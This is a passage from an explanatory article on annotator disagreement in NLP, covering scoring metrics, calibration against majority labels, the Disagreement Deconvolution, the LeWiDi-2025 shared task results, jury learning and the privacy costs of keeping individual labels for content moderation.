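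The organisers of Learning With Disagreements, a competition for models of this kind, used cross-entropy until 2023. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that the organisers replaced it after a 2024 study by Rizzi and colleagues found that it behaves counterintuitively. For yes-or-no labels, they now use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares. The overconfident model scores |0.99 − 0.60| + |0.01 − 0.40| = 0.78, and the accurate one scores 0.

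Predictions on rating scales can be scored with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates a reply 1 for sarcasm, a model that predicts 2 has a distance of 1 and a model that predicts 6 has a distance of 5. The Manhattan distance between the rating distributions would be the same for both errors.

The Manhattan distance can favour overconfident models when panels are small. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply ironic, and five of them label it. A model that correctly predicts 90% will have an average distance of 0.24 from the observed votes, while a model that predicts 100% will have an average distance of 0.20. The second model scores better because five people will often all agree by chance. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, since its average is lowest when the model predicts the true share. With about five annotators per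 item, reporting both measures would be sensible.

### Why ordinary calibration scores mislead

Calibration tests measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the items on which it is 80% confident, it should get 80% right. Researchers usually count an answer as right if it matches the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority label makes no sense when people disagree about the answer.

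Suppose 60% of people would label each of 100 comments "toxic", and the panels are large enough for "toxic" to win every vote. A model that gives each comment a 60% probability of being toxic matches the population exactly. But all 100 of its answers agree with the majority label, so a calibration test against those labels rates it underconfident by 40 percentage points, while passing a model that gives each comment a 100% probability.

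Baan and colleagues instead propose comparing the model with people on each item in three ways: whether its probabilities match the shares of people who chose each label, whether it ranks the labels in the same order, and whether its overall uncertainty matches how divided people are. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, and a model predicts 60%, 10% and 30%. Its overall uncertainty is exactly right, but it has swapped the probabilities of the two less popular labels.

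### How many people would agree with a verdict

Even a model that perfectly predicts how people will split on each item must choose a single label, which some people will reject. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores a classifier's decisions against individual people's opinions, after removing an estimate of their labelling mistakes.

They estimate slips from cases in which somebody labelled the same item twice. If a person departs from their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, two of their answers will differ at the rate

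r = 2p(1 − p)

In a large collection of online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that about 60% of annotators had called toxic. This implies that about 18% of answers were slips, meaning they differed from the person's usual answer. Correcting for these slips changes a 60–40 vote to about 65–35. The classifier is then scored on each comment by the share of people whose usual answer it matches.

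The correction sharply lowered apparent performance. The metric was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. A leading type of classifier scored 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against individuals' usual answers. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's verdict also scored only 0.73. By contrast, such a classifier would be 99.7% accurate at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, a task on which people mostly agree.

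Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's score as the highest any classifier could reach. That is true of accuracy, but not of ROC AUC, which measures ranking. The imaginary classifier gives the same output for a comment that 51% of people call toxic as for one that 99% call toxic, so a model that ranked comments by those percentages could get a higher ROC AUC.

The slip correction also seems incomplete. The researchers checked it on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, comparing the ROC AUC before and after correction with its value against those people's most frequent answers. The correction closed about a third of the gap. On the whole collection, the imaginary classifier scored 0.70 without any correction. If the correction falls equally short there, the true figure would be about 0.80, close to the 0.81 the researchers got from a second way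 of estimating slips. The drop from a perfect score is still large, but less of it may come from real differences of opinion than the headline result suggests.

### The 2025 shared task

The 2023 edition of Learning With Disagreements focused on subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. The 2025 edition had four datasets, none of them about moderation, emotion or summaries. Fifteen teams submitted predictions of the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. The table compares the best score on each dataset with a simple baseline that always predicted the most common distribution or label in the training data. A score of 0 is perfect, but the scales differ between rows.

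| Dataset | Annotators | Distribution: best | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: best | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in English replies, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 506 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

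The irony dataset most resembles moderation data because many annotators each labelled a small part of it. The winning system got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other system did significantly better than the baseline.

The margins were much larger on the last two datasets, where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their choices in writing. The three systems that best predicted individuals' labels on these datasets used the explanations. An explanation can reveal the label, so the results may not carry over to datasets without explanations.

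Opt-ICL, a system by Sorensen and Choi, came first overall in both tasks. The team trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, they put as many of that person's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. They then combined the individual predictions into a distribution, as the other two leading teams did. When they removed parts of the system, they found that the earlier labels were essential, demographics made almost no difference, and the extra datasets helped only with irony.

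The twinhter team's smaller model did best on the two datasets with four annotators, so a large language model isn't always necessary. Another team found that annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions. But every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition did not measure how well the systems predict the responses of people absent from that data. A platform would need such predictions to anticipate most of its users' reactions.

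### When a platform still needs one answer

A platform must eventually leave a post up or take it down. If annotators disagree because the rule is vague, the platform can write a clearer codebook, which has sharply raised agreement in several experiments. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot to test whether clarification helps. In their example, annotators sort religious opinion from fact. They should agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual, but they may still disagree about a sympathetic comment that ends "Bless them!"

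Kraus and Kroll warn against defining everything. They retell the story of a study of television violence whose researchers pursued agreement so hard that their codebook put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted. This is a strong objection to using such a codebook to measure public opinion. The objection is weaker when a platform wants to enforce a rule consistently, although users may not respect a rule that produces such results.

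A system can also abstain when it expects disagreement. In Davani and colleagues' hate speech experiment, the variance of the predicted votes, which could range from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.05 when the majority verdict was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. Withholding the uncertain verdicts would therefore have avoided many errors, but not those where the predicted votes agreed on a wrong answer. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) also uses disagreement among annotators to decide when a model should abstain. On a live platform, abstaining still affects users, because the post is either visible or hidden while it awaits a decision.

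Sending items that people disagree on to human reviewers leaves the outcome partly to luck, and a small panel barely changes that. If 40% of reviewers would leave a post up, it has a 40% chance of staying up with one reviewer and a 35% chance with a panel of three. Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions. A platform that recorded the split and the reasons for it could use them in later appeals and when revising its rules.

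The remaining option is to state whose judgement counts. Jury learning does this, and its designers suggest varying the jury by subject, for instance by including more women when a comment may be misogynistic. Davani and colleagues similarly propose that an international platform could use one model and adjust its predictions to local values.

The choice of jurors can decide the verdict. Suppose 70% of the group that a comment targets would call it toxic, but only 20% of other people would. A jury of 12 with seven members from the targeted group would cast 5.9 votes for "toxic" on average, just under half. With eight members from that group, the average would be 6.4, just over half. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a developer could find out when replacing one juror would be enough.

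### The case for and against keeping every label

Xu and colleagues make the most ambitious argument for perspectivism. They value the variety of human judgements for its own sake, whether or not preserving it improves a model's scores, and urge researchers to publish every annotator's labels. Kraus and Kroll argue more practically that if users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on those users' judgements. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) adds that "fixing" a dataset by minimising disagreement is likely to hide why annotators disagree.

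Some of the variation is error, however, and keeping it can do harm. In Ivey and colleagues' politeness experiment, classifiers trained on majority votes matched the groups' label distributions better than classifiers trained on every annotator's labels. Sparse data may explain part of the difference, since the latter classifiers had a separate output for each annotator, and each output learned from only that person's labels. Still, the result suggests that raw labels are not always the most faithful record of what people think. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to separate real variation from error. A second round of labelling, as in Chew and colleagues' examples, would help to tell them apart.

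Small panels of annotators often make a divisive comment look unanimous, which is a more serious problem for scoring than for training. A classifier trained on thousands of similar comments can average out these sampling errors and still learn the true share of people who would choose each label. A score for one comment relies on a single panel, so researchers need larger panels for test data than for training data. They may also need to recruit minority groups deliberately, because adding annotators at random is an expensive way to reach them.

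Keeping individual labels also creates a privacy risk. Jury learning requires developers to store annotators' traits, such as race and political affiliation. Ivey and colleagues concede that NUTMEG could encourage the collection of personal data, but think better representation outweighs the risk. Clustering needs only an anonymous number for each annotator, though the labels themselves can be revealing. Sap and colleagues found that ratings of just five anti-Black posts were related to people's beliefs about race, so anyone who could link published labels to a name might learn something about that person's politics.

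Even a large, careful and representative panel cannot settle what a platform ought to do. A panel that mirrored the US population would include people with racist beliefs in proportion to their numbers. It would give a good estimate of how many Americans find an anti-Black post offensive, but the platform would still have to decide whether tolerance based on prejudice should count in the post's favour. The platform could give more weight to the people a post targets, but it would have to justify that choice with a moral argument rather than survey results.

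Gordon and colleagues accept this and hold developers responsible for making the choice openly. They also note that jury learning depends on developers' good intentions, since a developer could just as easily choose a jury that outvotes a minority. If platforms published the composition of their juries, outsiders could see the choice, but users would still need a way to challenge it.
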